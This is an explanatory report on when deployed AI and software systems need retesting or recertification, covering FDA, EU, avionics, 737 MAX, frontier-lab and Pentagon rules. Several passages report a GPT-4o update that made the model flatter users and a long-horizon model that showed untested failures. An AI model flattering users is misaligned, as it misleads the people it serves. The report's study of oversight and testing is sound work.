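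A new use can undermine an approval even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Suppose analysts view every recording and use the classifier as a second opinion. Later, to save time, they view only the recordings it flags. The classifier still misses 3 percent of launches, but now nobody views the recordings of those launches. The official can keep the test results but has to reconsider the threshold and whether 97 percent is good enough.

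If a new group of users adopts the classifier, the operator needs to test it with them, because less experienced officers may trust a high score too much. If the classifier moves to a new region, the operator can keep the results for each type of launch but needs to run local tests, as a second operator would.

### Alerts, incidents and new kinds of fault

A monitoring alert should lead to recertification only if a review confirms that something has changed for the worse. Otherwise, the 73 false alarms a year in the earlier example would each trigger a recertification.

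An incident should always lead to a formal decision, but that decision may not require much testing. A classifier that catches 97.1 percent of launches has about a 59 percent chance of missing at least one in 30, so a single miss is consistent with its approval. The decision should depend more on the cause of the miss. If thick cloud hid the plume and the tests had included such cases, the test results are still valid. If the missile was of a type the classifier had not been trained or tested on, engineers need new evidence about that type, and the recording should go into future tests.

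The discovery of a new class of fault is the easiest trigger to overlook because the operator's own system has not changed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained for long tasks and released to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that pre-release tests had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. Older models still in use should also take such tests, since the ones they passed did not check for these faults.

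Sometimes the approval standard becomes inadequate. In August 2026, OpenAI described its original Preparedness Framework, largely written in December 2023, as obsolete for models that can hack autonomously, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. An approval under such a standard needs another review even if the model and its surroundings haven't changed.

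### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI get permission for some changes in advance. A manufacturer includes a predetermined change control plan in its application to sell the device. If FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) explains. The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

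Vecchione writes in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their impact. Some modifications still require a new application. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding which ones do, according to Brown and Szewczyk (2025) in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*.

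An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps a user position an ultrasound probe to take usable images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a protocol for future changes to its algorithm. The protocol covered how the manufacturer would test a change and what results would be acceptable.

A plan for the missile classifier might allow retraining on new recordings from the same satellite, but it would not cover a new sensor. The retrained version would have to catch at least as many long and short burns as the old one, raise no more false alarms, and miss no more than five test launches that the old version caught. If it failed, the old version would stay in use.

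This arrangement saves time because the official sets the tests and pass marks once, before anyone is under pressure to release an update. Its weakness is that engineers must foresee both the change and the ways it could go wrong. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, would have passed under a plan with no sycophancy test.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or education. Before selling one, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that alters its intended purpose, or one that affects its compliance and that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider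 specified in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count.

These obligations do not apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. The obligations will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

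The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover a missile-warning classifier even in Europe. Armed forces set their own rules for changes to such systems. The definition is still a useful model, but a provider must judge whether an unplanned change affects compliance to know whether a new assessment is necessary. The provider may not be able to tell without testing, and even testing can miss a problem. In Anthropic's case, the harmful prompt instruction had passed weeks of tests.

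### When AI developers re-evaluate their models

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) addresses this difficulty by using a smaller check to decide whether to repeat the full assessment. Google fully assesses a new frontier model for dangerous capabilities before first releasing it outside the company. After each further round of training, it checks whether the model has gained significant new abilities, partly by using general benchmarks, and it may also run shorter versions of its safety tests. It repeats the full assessment if the gain could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Google also calls such a change a "substantial modification", but it uses its own definition of the term.

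OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is closer to the list of triggers in the table. For models under the EU Act, the company will reassess risks and update its safety report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting those risks no longer hold. Its examples are further training that significantly changes a model's abilities, a riskier use or connection to other OpenAI systems, and a serious incident. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

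Every six months OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and it can skip the update if a model's capabilities haven't materially changed. This exception wouldn't suit the infrared classifier, because another country can change its missiles while the classifier's abilities stay the same.

OpenAI requires separate reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and from staff use to public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists different protections for each stage: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during staff use, and defences against large-scale misuse after release. In the table's terms, each move is a new use by a new user group, even if the weights are identical. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes going further by requiring written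 safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines scheduled reports with reports triggered by specific events. The company publishes a risk report on its models every three to six months. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

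These frameworks are mainly designed to catch models that have become more dangerous, usually because they have gained new abilities. A warning classifier is more likely to become dangerous by performing worse, so its operator would need triggers for declines in performance as well as for new abilities.

### Too many triggers, or too few

If every change requires a full recertification, the operator will be slow to fix faults. Suppose the software around the classifier gets a security patch every two weeks and recertification takes a month. Each patch would either wait behind the previous one or go in without approval. OpenAI's change to GPT-4o's prompt on that Sunday night was itself a trigger event, and a month-long review would have left users with the flattering model for longer.

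Frequent testing also leaves less time for thorough testing. An early version of Anthropic's policy required a comprehensive assessment after every three months of accumulated improvements from further training. In October 2024 the company extended this to six months, because teams on the shorter schedule had to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive tests and better methods.

A sensible compromise is to require a short automatic test for every change, and a larger one if the results differ or the change is on a list of serious ones. Operators should also get advance permission to restore the last approved version, because restoring it needs less evidence than installing something new, provided the old version still works with the current hardware and software. In September 2025, Anthropic rolled back the code on Sonnet 4 as a precaution, even though it could not reproduce the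 word-selection bug there.

Triggers can also be too narrow, so that a long series of small changes never requires recertification. Suppose an update requires recertification only if it lowers the detection rate by more than half a point. Ten updates that each lowered it by 0.4 points would all pass, and the rate would fall from 97 to 93 percent. Engineers might not notice each loss, since it is smaller than the standard error of a test on 1,000 launches.

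The remedy is to compare each new version with the last one that went through full testing, not just with its immediate predecessor. Google's framework uses this comparison to check for new capabilities. In the example, the total loss would exceed half a point at the second update. The test might miss a loss that small because of chance variation, but a four-point loss after ten updates would be unmistakable.

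Small changes can also interact. OpenAI believes that several changes in the GPT-4o update may have combined to cause the flattery, though each had looked beneficial alone. Five optional changes allow 32 combinations, far too many to test fully each time, so engineers should at least test the exact combination they intend to release. OpenAI did that and still missed the problem, because no test measured the behaviour that had changed. Operators therefore also need to limit how many changes they make, or how much time passes, between full tests, even if every small test passes.

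## What must be recertified when avionics software changes, and how does machine learning alter that?

When aircraft makers change conventional software, they can usually show that the change affects only part of the program and retest only that part, because engineers have recorded which requirement each piece of code implements and which tests check it. Nobody can make such a record for a neural network's weights, so engineers have to retest the whole network after retraining it.

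### From requirement to code to test

The main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. EUROCAE, a European standards body, publishes the same standard as ED-12C. It isn't law, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, accepts it in FAA's *AC 20-115D* as one way to comply with the rules. Before writing the software, engineers assess what would happen if it failed, and the worst outcome sets its assurance level:

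| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect on its decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every statement and decision |
| C | Major, with much more work for the crew and possible injuries | 62 | Every statement |
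| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | No set amount |

A level specifies how careful the work must be and doesn't correspond to a failure rate. Engineers can estimate how often a pump will break, but software doesn't wear out, and nobody can test it for the billion flight hours needed to confirm that a catastrophic failure is rare enough.

Engineers start from what the aircraft system must do and write high-level requirements for the software, then low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, and then the code. At levels A to C, they link each item to the one above it and to the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links down to check that the code fulfils every requirement, or up to check that every piece of code serves one. If the tests don't run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

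In change impact analysis, engineers use these links to identify what a modification can affect and therefore what they must verify again. They also consider effects that the links don't capture, such as whether the program still runs fast enough and fits in memory. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) gives non-binding advice on this analysis. Aerospace Industries Association (2022) adds that engineers must now also consider whether a change affects cybersecurity.

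### A one-line fix

In an invented example, a flight-control computer limits how fast the elevator, the hinged surface on the tail that pitches the nose up or down, can move. A low-level requirement sets the limit at 20 degrees per second in both directions. The computer issues 40 commands a second, so each command may differ from the last by at most 0.5 degrees. The programmer wrote a line that cuts larger nose-up steps to 0.5 degrees but forgot the matching line for nose-down steps. The tests tried only nose-up movements but still exercised every line of the code, so measuring coverage couldn't reveal the missing line.

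The fix is to add

if (step < −0.5) step = −0.5

and the impact analysis might go as follows:

1. The requirement was right all along, so it stays the same. Engineers review the new line and add the missing nose-down tests.
2. The function sends its output to the elevator's actuator and to a monitor that compares two computers. Engineers rerun the tests of both connections.
3. The new line takes time to run. Engineers recalculate the program's longest running time and check that it still fits within the 25 milliseconds between commands.
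4. They rebuild the program and compare its machine code with the old version, to confirm that nothing else has changed.
5. The navigation display runs in a separate partition, which stops one program from overwriting another's memory or using up its time. Engineers keep all the evidence for the display.

The engineers also have to consider how the change will affect the aircraft's flight. Suppose that recovering from a stall takes 15 degrees of nose-down elevator. The old software commanded this in one step, but the corrected software needs 30 steps, or three quarters of a second. They therefore have to repeat the stall tests, and may discover that the requirement itself was a mistake.

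### Which changes need approval?

The manufacturer also has to classify the fix. Under US rules, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can approve minor changes by a method agreed with the FAA, but must apply for approval of major ones and supply evidence. The elevator fix is short but would probably be major because it affects stall recovery, while a thousand-line cleanup of a maintenance screen could be minor.

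Under another regulation, the changed-product rule, a modified aircraft must by default meet the safety requirements in force when the manufacturer applies for the change. The manufacturer may use older requirements if the change isn't "significant", for parts of the aircraft the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer requirements would be impractical or add little safety. A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold.

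That criterion would suit AI models well, since distribution shift often means that an assumption behind the approval has failed. But the changed-product rule applies only when someone proposes to change the aircraft. An aircraft's type certificate, the approval of its design, normally has no expiry date, and the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat the software tests every few years. This is usually reasonable for conventional software, because the code does the same thing each year and the requirements describe physical conditions that change little. A classifier that recognises other countries' missiles doesn't operate in such stable conditions.

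### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX went into service in 2017 as a modification of a design first certified in 1967. Its larger engines changed how it handled at steep nose-up angles, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

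According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time early in development. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

Boeing had rated an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", and kept that rating after the redesign. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out MCAS's reliance on one sensor at a time, because aircraft designers must not let any single failure cause a catastrophe.

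The rating assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had called the result catastrophic. The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard had left out the false sensor reading that could trigger MCAS and the other cockpit alerts it would cause. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings repeatedly activated MCAS on two airliners, and both crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

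An international panel of regulators reviewed the certification at the FAA's request. The panel found that the documents Boeing submitted did not evaluate MCAS "as a complete and integrated function", according to Reuters. It also found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to make an independent assessment, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

Tracing requirements to code would not have exposed this problem. A program can meet a requirement for 2.5 degrees and pass every test even if the assessment of what 2.5 degrees could do to the aircraft is wrong. That assessment also determines the assurance level, so an error in it can weaken the later checks as well.

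The FAA's summary of its own review (2022) lists the original MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the amount it moved the stabiliser as separate safety issues. The redesigned MCAS compares two sensors and activates once per event, and pilots can overcome it with the control column alone. Boeing also had to submit an integrated safety assessment and fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures could combine to cause an accident (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022).

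A deployed model's authority can grow too, for example if officers stop waiting for radar to confirm the missile classifier's warnings. The operator then has to reassess the hazard, because an error that used to be a nuisance could now cause a catastrophe.

### Why impact analysis fails for a neural network

Engineers still write requirements for a neural network, such as a minimum detection rate, and code to run it. But the code mostly multiplies inputs by weights and adds up the results, and it can be identical for a network that finds runways and one that finds missiles. A single test image may exercise every line. The coverage measurement that DO-178C relies on would then be perfect, but it would provide almost no information about what the network has learned.

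People write conventional code so that other people can read it and trace it to a requirement. A machine produces the detailed design of a neural network, and nobody can trace that design directly to what the aircraft needs, because what the network has learned is in its weights and no weight corresponds to a requirement. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a standard for machine learning in aviation, and their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) identifies this lack of traceability as the gap in existing methods.

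Retraining then removes the other thing that impact analysis needs, which is a change confined to one place. In the simplest form of training, software updates each weight w by

new w = old w − η × ∂E/∂w

where E is the error on the training examples, ∂E/∂w is how fast that error changes with the weight, and η sets the size of the step. The middle quantity is rarely exactly zero, so retraining usually alters nearly every weight.

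A toy classifier with only two weights is enough to see the consequence. It calculates

score = w₁ × brightness + w₂ × growth

and reports a launch if the score is above 1. Both weights start at 1. A wildfire with a brightness of 0.9 and a growth of 0.3 scores 1.2, a false alarm. Retraining on this mistake reduces each weight in proportion to its input, to 0.73 and 0.91, and the wildfire's score falls to 0.93. But a real launch with a brightness of 0.5 and a growth of 0.6 used to score 1.10 and now scores 0.91, so the classifier misses it. With two weights, an engineer could work out which launches were at risk. With millions of weights and thousands of pixels, that is rarely possible.

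Engineers can limit the change by retraining only the network's last layer. This leaves most weights unchanged, but any answer could still change because every answer passes through that layer.

Impact analysis still works outside the network. SAE International and EUROCAE's draft groups the model and its data processing into a "machine learning constituent", which engineers assess as one unit, and leaves the rest of the aircraft to existing standards. If a retrained model uses the same inputs, produces the same type of output and takes no longer to run, engineers can keep most of the evidence for the software around it. They still have to check any function that depended on the old model's pattern of errors.

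### Learning assurance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants developers to replace the missing links with evidence about the data and the training, an approach it calls learning assurance. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation regulators, EASA (2026) explains that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". One example is a camera system that helps pilots find the runway.

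The developer first defines the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the model is supposed to work. For the camera, these could include the distance, height, light, visibility and runway surface. An approach in thick fog might be outside the domain, in which case the system should warn the pilots not to rely on it.

If each of the five conditions has four ranges, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and a dataset with 100 images of each would contain 102,400 images. A sixth condition with four ranges would quadruple that, so developers have to decide which combinations matter most. EASA doesn't prescribe tools for this work, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a method for deriving the domain step by step from the system's intended use.

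The developer then collects and labels the data, records their sources, and keeps the training and test sets independent. Two frames from the same landing look almost alike, so putting one in each set would make the test too easy. Splitting the data by flight, or better, by airport, avoids this.

While training the model, engineers record the network's structure, the training settings, the software versions and the random starting values so that others can repeat the training. They then verify the model on the test data, checking each part of the domain separately, and on blurred or noisy images.

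Engineers test the verified model again on the aircraft computer that will run it. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes this as a W-shaped process, compared with the single V of conventional development. The first V covers designing and validating the model, and the second covers implementing it and verifying it on the target hardware.

Monitoring continues once the aircraft is in service. EASA's proposed rules would require organisations to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. The runway camera would be fairly easy to monitor, because software could compare its estimates with satellite navigation on every landing. The missile classifier would be harder to monitor, because there is no similarly steady supply of correct answers about launches to check it against.

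These steps also show what to repeat after retraining. If the domain is the same, the developer can keep the domain definition, the data requirements and much of the data, but has to document the new training run and repeat the verification and hardware tests in full. If an airline wants to use the camera on snow-covered runways for the first time, the developer has to start again from the domain definition.

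### What the new rules allow

A frozen model keeps the same weights from its approval until someone approves a new version, while a continually learning model adjusts its weights during use. Three documents will largely shape how European regulators, and probably others, treat each kind.

In the second issue of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA gives developers guidance on models that they train in advance and freeze at approval. It also asks developers to collect data in service to check that the assumptions of the safety assessment still hold. EASA (2026) has since consulted on a third issue, which adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation.

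EASA's rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07, would turn much of this into formal specifications. EASA told Halldale that the proposal doesn't permit continuous learning during operations in certified environments. Developers may retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented change. In-service monitoring tracks declining performance and emerging risks. The results can prompt such a change but can't alter the model directly.

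The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324, the SAE and EUROCAE standard, covers only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only non-adaptive models at level C or below. The standard deals mainly with development, so a retrained model would need new evidence before going into service.

| Document | Retraining | Data from service | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper | In advance, with the model frozen at approval | Checks on safety assumptions | Second issue published; comments on the third closed in August 2026 |
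| NPA 2025-07 | Offline, through controlled changes | Monitoring for deviations and new risks | Comments closed in March 2026; responses and a second proposal still to come |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Offline only | No learning from it during operation | Draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026 |

*EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, September 2026) gives the status of the rulemaking proposal. The second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. The SAE and EUROCAE standard is late. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. The later date is from EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*.

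The committee's presentation describes a deployed model as software that is either "correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". But it also equates safety in machine learning with performance at agreed thresholds, and distribution shift can cause even a frozen model's performance to fall below its threshold.

There are still good reasons to begin with frozen models. Test results apply to one set of weights, so they would no longer apply after the first day to a model that learned during every flight. An airline with 200 aircraft could soon have 200 different models, none of them the one the regulator approved. After an accident, investigators would need to recover the exact weights in use at the time. The model could also learn the wrong thing, for example by adapting to a dirty camera lens and then performing worse after a mechanic cleaned it.

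Freezing a model delays corrections, since the model repeats its mistakes until the next version arrives. Engineers can avoid part of that delay by collecting new data and preparing the tests while the old version is still flying. Freezing also allows for reinforcement learning, which both EASA and the standards committee plan to cover, because engineers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze its weights before it flies.

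### Applications so far

Most of the published work concerns trials and functions whose failure would do limited harm. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers have fitted machine learning into the conventional process up to level C for some applications, including a system that reads runway signs. At higher levels, the usual verification methods are insufficient. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes work on running a model aboard a helicopter to estimate the helicopter's weight, which affects how much power it needs to hover.

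In September 2026, EASA exhibited ten AI systems chosen from 50 entries. Ryan reports that one of them, FOR-DEC AI, helps a crew organise information and compare options but leaves the decision to the pilot. EASA's 2023 roadmap mentions certification projects that had already used the agency's concept papers through special conditions, which are extra requirements for unusual designs. No regulator appears to have announced approving a neural network for an airborne function above level C.

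The missile classifier would probably be above that level, because a false warning or a missed attack could be catastrophic. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 would then exclude it. Aviation allows less rigorously developed equipment in a critical function if it is paired with an independent system. Under ARP4754, the usual system-level standard, one of the two can be at level C if the other is at level A and both would have to fail to cause a catastrophe. The classifier could qualify only if a conventional warning system met level A without it and officers never treated the classifier's warning as sufficient by itself.

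## How does the US Defense Department test software and AI after fielding?

The US Defense Department used to do most of its testing before it bought a system in quantity. It now expects testing and security monitoring to continue for as long as software is in use, and its AI rules provide for retesting after changes. But its two main rules on testing AI set no deadline for retesting an unchanged system, and the office that oversees operational testing lost most of its civilian posts in 2025.

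### Testing before production

In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system meets its specifications, usually under controlled conditions. In operational testing, ordinary troops use it under realistic conditions, often against a simulated enemy. Federal law bars a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until it has finished its initial operational tests. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983 to oversee operational testing independently and report to lawmakers.

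This order suits hardware because fixing a design flaw becomes much more expensive once a factory has built 500 copies. Software costs almost nothing to copy, and its developers may release several new versions before troops finish testing the first.

The Defense Innovation Board's (2018) list of bad software practices includes having operational testers certify a finished product before deployment. The board, a panel of outside advisers, instead recommended automated test environments that check the software as developers write it.

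The old approach is still common. GAO compared the department's test policies with leading commercial practices, such as involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds. The policies for software and urgent purchases reflected some of these practices, but those for major weapons and for a faster "middle tier" of programmes, which together account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

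### The software acquisition pathway

Since 2020 the department has had separate purchasing rules for software. A programme begins with a short planning phase and an agreement with future users about how they will take part. Developers then build a minimum viable product, an early version that users can try, and revise it based on their comments. The first version fit for operations is due within about a year of the start of funded development. After that, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition*, the programme must deliver new capabilities at least once a year, and security fixes sooner if necessary.

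This process has no single production decision, so testers have no natural point at which to stop. The annual minimum also means that a warning classifier bought this way would get new software around it every year, even if nobody retrained the model.

### Continuous authorization to operate

Before anyone can run software on a military network, an official has to grant it an authority to operate, which is a formal acceptance of its security risks. The Department of Defense's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) sets the rules. Traditionally, the approval lasted up to three years, after which the team had to apply again. According to a C4ISRNET opinion article, *How achievable is the continuous authority to operate model* (2024), waiting for this approval is often the longest step in deploying software.

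Continuous authorization replaces the scheduled renewal with monitoring. It works roughly as follows:

1. The system gets an ordinary authority to operate. Assessors check its security controls, such as encryption and access rules, and an official accepts the remaining risk.
2. The team demonstrates that it can monitor those controls continuously, defend the system against attacks as they happen, and build every release through an approved, secure process.
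3. The official grants continuous authorization. New releases that pass the automated security tests can then go into use without a separate approval.
4. The official keeps receiving the monitoring results and can withdraw the authorization if the risk exceeds the agreed limit.

MeriTalk reported that the department published a guide to this process in April 2024. In September 2025 the department announced a successor to the whole security framework. The successor also relies on automation and continuous monitoring.

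This procedure resembles continuous vetting more than any of the department's others. Both use monitoring to maintain an approval that used to expire on a schedule. One difference is that the official approves both the software and the team's process for building it, whereas an adjudicator can't approve the process that produces a person's future conduct.

The approval covers security, though, and a secure model can still be wrong. A missile classifier could be uncompromised and fully patched but miss one launch in eight because the country being monitored had changed its missiles. Its authority to operate would remain valid because no security control had failed.

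### Testing as a continuum

The newest general rule is *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. It took effect on 8 September 2026 and combines developmental and operational testing into one "seamless continuum". A single test can supply data for both, but testers evaluate the data separately for each. Operational testers must also accept automated test results, security scans and data from systems in use if this evidence is realistic enough.

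The instruction requires software teams to supplement automated testing with periodic cybersecurity tests by independent government testers, who validate the automated findings and look for other ways to attack the system. These tests help because automated scans check for weaknesses that someone has already described, and a skilled attacker may find a new one. The department has therefore kept periodic examinations in cybersecurity, the field where it has gone furthest with continuous monitoring.

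The requirements for AI are less extensive. Each part of the department must set measurable performance benchmarks for an AI capability, verify that it meets them before deployment, and monitor them continuously in operation. The instruction's section on AI doesn't require periodic independent tests of performance like those required for security. It also includes no guidance on monitoring a benchmark without ground-truth labels, which for the missile classifier would mean measuring a detection rate with hardly any confirmed launches.

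Benchmarks can also measure the wrong thing. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warned that technical measures of a model may not correspond directly to its performance in operations, and advised testers to keep revising the measures. For example, a classifier could meet its detection benchmark and still be of little use if its warnings arrived too late.

The same instruction covers software written with AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a function critical to safety or security. The reviewer is supposed to catch a faulty change before release, but the rule doesn't require a new operational test afterwards.

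### Retesting autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has a more specific retesting rule. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected.

After initial operational testing, developers must test any further change to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. They should use automated tools such as simulation where feasible. The tests must also identify any new "operating states". Each new or revised state then gets its own tests at DOT&E's direction. A change in how the weapon can move between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

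An invented anti-drone gun shows how this works. It has four states: off, searching, tracking and firing. It can move from tracking to firing only when an operator presses a button. Consider three possible updates:

- The gun gains a state in which it tracks two drones at once. Testers examine that state.
- The gun can now move from tracking to firing without the button. This changes the permitted moves between states, so it may need a whole new operational test.
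- Engineers retrain the network that recognises drones. The states and the permitted moves are the same as before, but the network may now mistake a small aircraft for a drone.

The third update could be the most dangerous, but on a natural reading it would not trigger either of the special tests, only the general duty to retest after changes. Engineers who treated the network like any other part of the software might check that the stop button still worked without ever measuring which objects the new network recognised.

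A separate directive requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them before fielding. A modified weapon needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those originally approved. A major retraining would qualify, but the directive doesn't define "substantially". It exempts semi-autonomous weapons and some human-supervised defensive weapons, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

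The directive also requires the military service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in the operating environment that call for more testing, even if nobody has modified the weapon. Before fielding, officials must confirm that a system is in place to detect changes in the environment, the input data and how people use the weapon. The directive requires officials to review training and doctrine periodically, but not the weapon's tests.

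The 2012 version of the directive required these measures to "ensure" that weapons would function as intended. The current wording is "sufficient confidence", which Scharre (2023), an expert on autonomous weapons, calls a softer requirement. It is more realistic, because no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave in every situation, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

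The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons, so it would probably not cover the missile classifier. A classifier might count as part of a weapon system if it passed targets to missile-defence interceptors, but not if it only warned officers.

### The AI test manual

The classifier fits better under Manual 5000.101, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which covers AI-enabled systems whether or not they are weapons. The manual focuses on supervised learning, which is how the classifier was trained. It excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature.

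The manual separates the data into four sets. Developers have a training set and a validation set, which they use to choose settings such as the size of the network. They share a test set with the government's testers so that both measure the finished model the same way. The testers also keep an independent set that developers never see. It should include unfamiliar cases as well as ones like the training data, and it should grow over time.

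A growing test set can hide a problem if testers report only the overall score. Suppose a classifier catches 970 of the 1,000 launches in the original set but only 85 of 100 recent ones. Its overall score is

(970 + 85) ÷ 1,100 = 95.9 percent

which looks close to the original 97 percent. The 85 percent on recent launches is a far better guide to how the classifier performs now, so testers should report it separately.

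For the period after fielding, the manual requires several things:

- The programme manager must write down in advance which criteria will trigger new operational tests.
- The test strategy must list the measures that testers will need to re-evaluate as sensors, data and threats change.
- Testers must support monitoring of the system in use, including automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier version.
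- Testers must help to detect data drift in time.

This is close to the monitoring and trigger-based recertification that an operator of the missile classifier would need. But the manual leaves the triggers to the programme manager, whose success may depend partly on keeping the system in service. It doesn't set a minimum list of triggers, a size of performance drop that always requires a test, or a maximum time between tests, so a manager could comply with either a strict plan or a very lenient one.

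The Defense Department's developmental testing office says on its page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that the methods and tools for assessing AI are still emerging and that comprehensive testing is a challenge for many AI components.

### Which rules are still in force?

Both rules appear to have survived the department's recent reforms. A testing guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) still lists Directive 3000.09 as policy. In July 2026, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued for updating the definitions, which suggests that the Pentagon had not yet replaced them. The September 2026 software instruction cites Instruction 5000.98, which the AI manual implements, as governing operational tests. The software instruction's paragraph on testing names several manuals but not the one on AI,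 so a software team that followed only those references could overlook it.

| Rule | What can prompt new tests or review | Would it cover the missile classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous authorization | A security risk above the agreed limit | Yes, for security only |
| Directive 3000.09 | Any change to the weapon, or a relevant change in its environment | Probably not |
| AI test manual | Criteria written by the programme manager | Probably |
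| 2026 software instruction | Continuous monitoring of benchmarks | Yes |

### Cuts to the test office

Much of the retesting rule for weapons applies only "as directed by" DOT&E, so it depends on that office having enough staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut staff and any functions that the law did not require. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that he also ended all its contractor support within seven days.

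According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the number of civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. The breakdown by office in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) starts from a lower total, perhaps because it omits some posts, but reaches the same figure for June 2025:

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
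|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Space and strategic warfare, the area most relevant to missile warning, has regained more than half of the posts it lost. In January 2026, the office as a whole had only about half as many posts as before the order.

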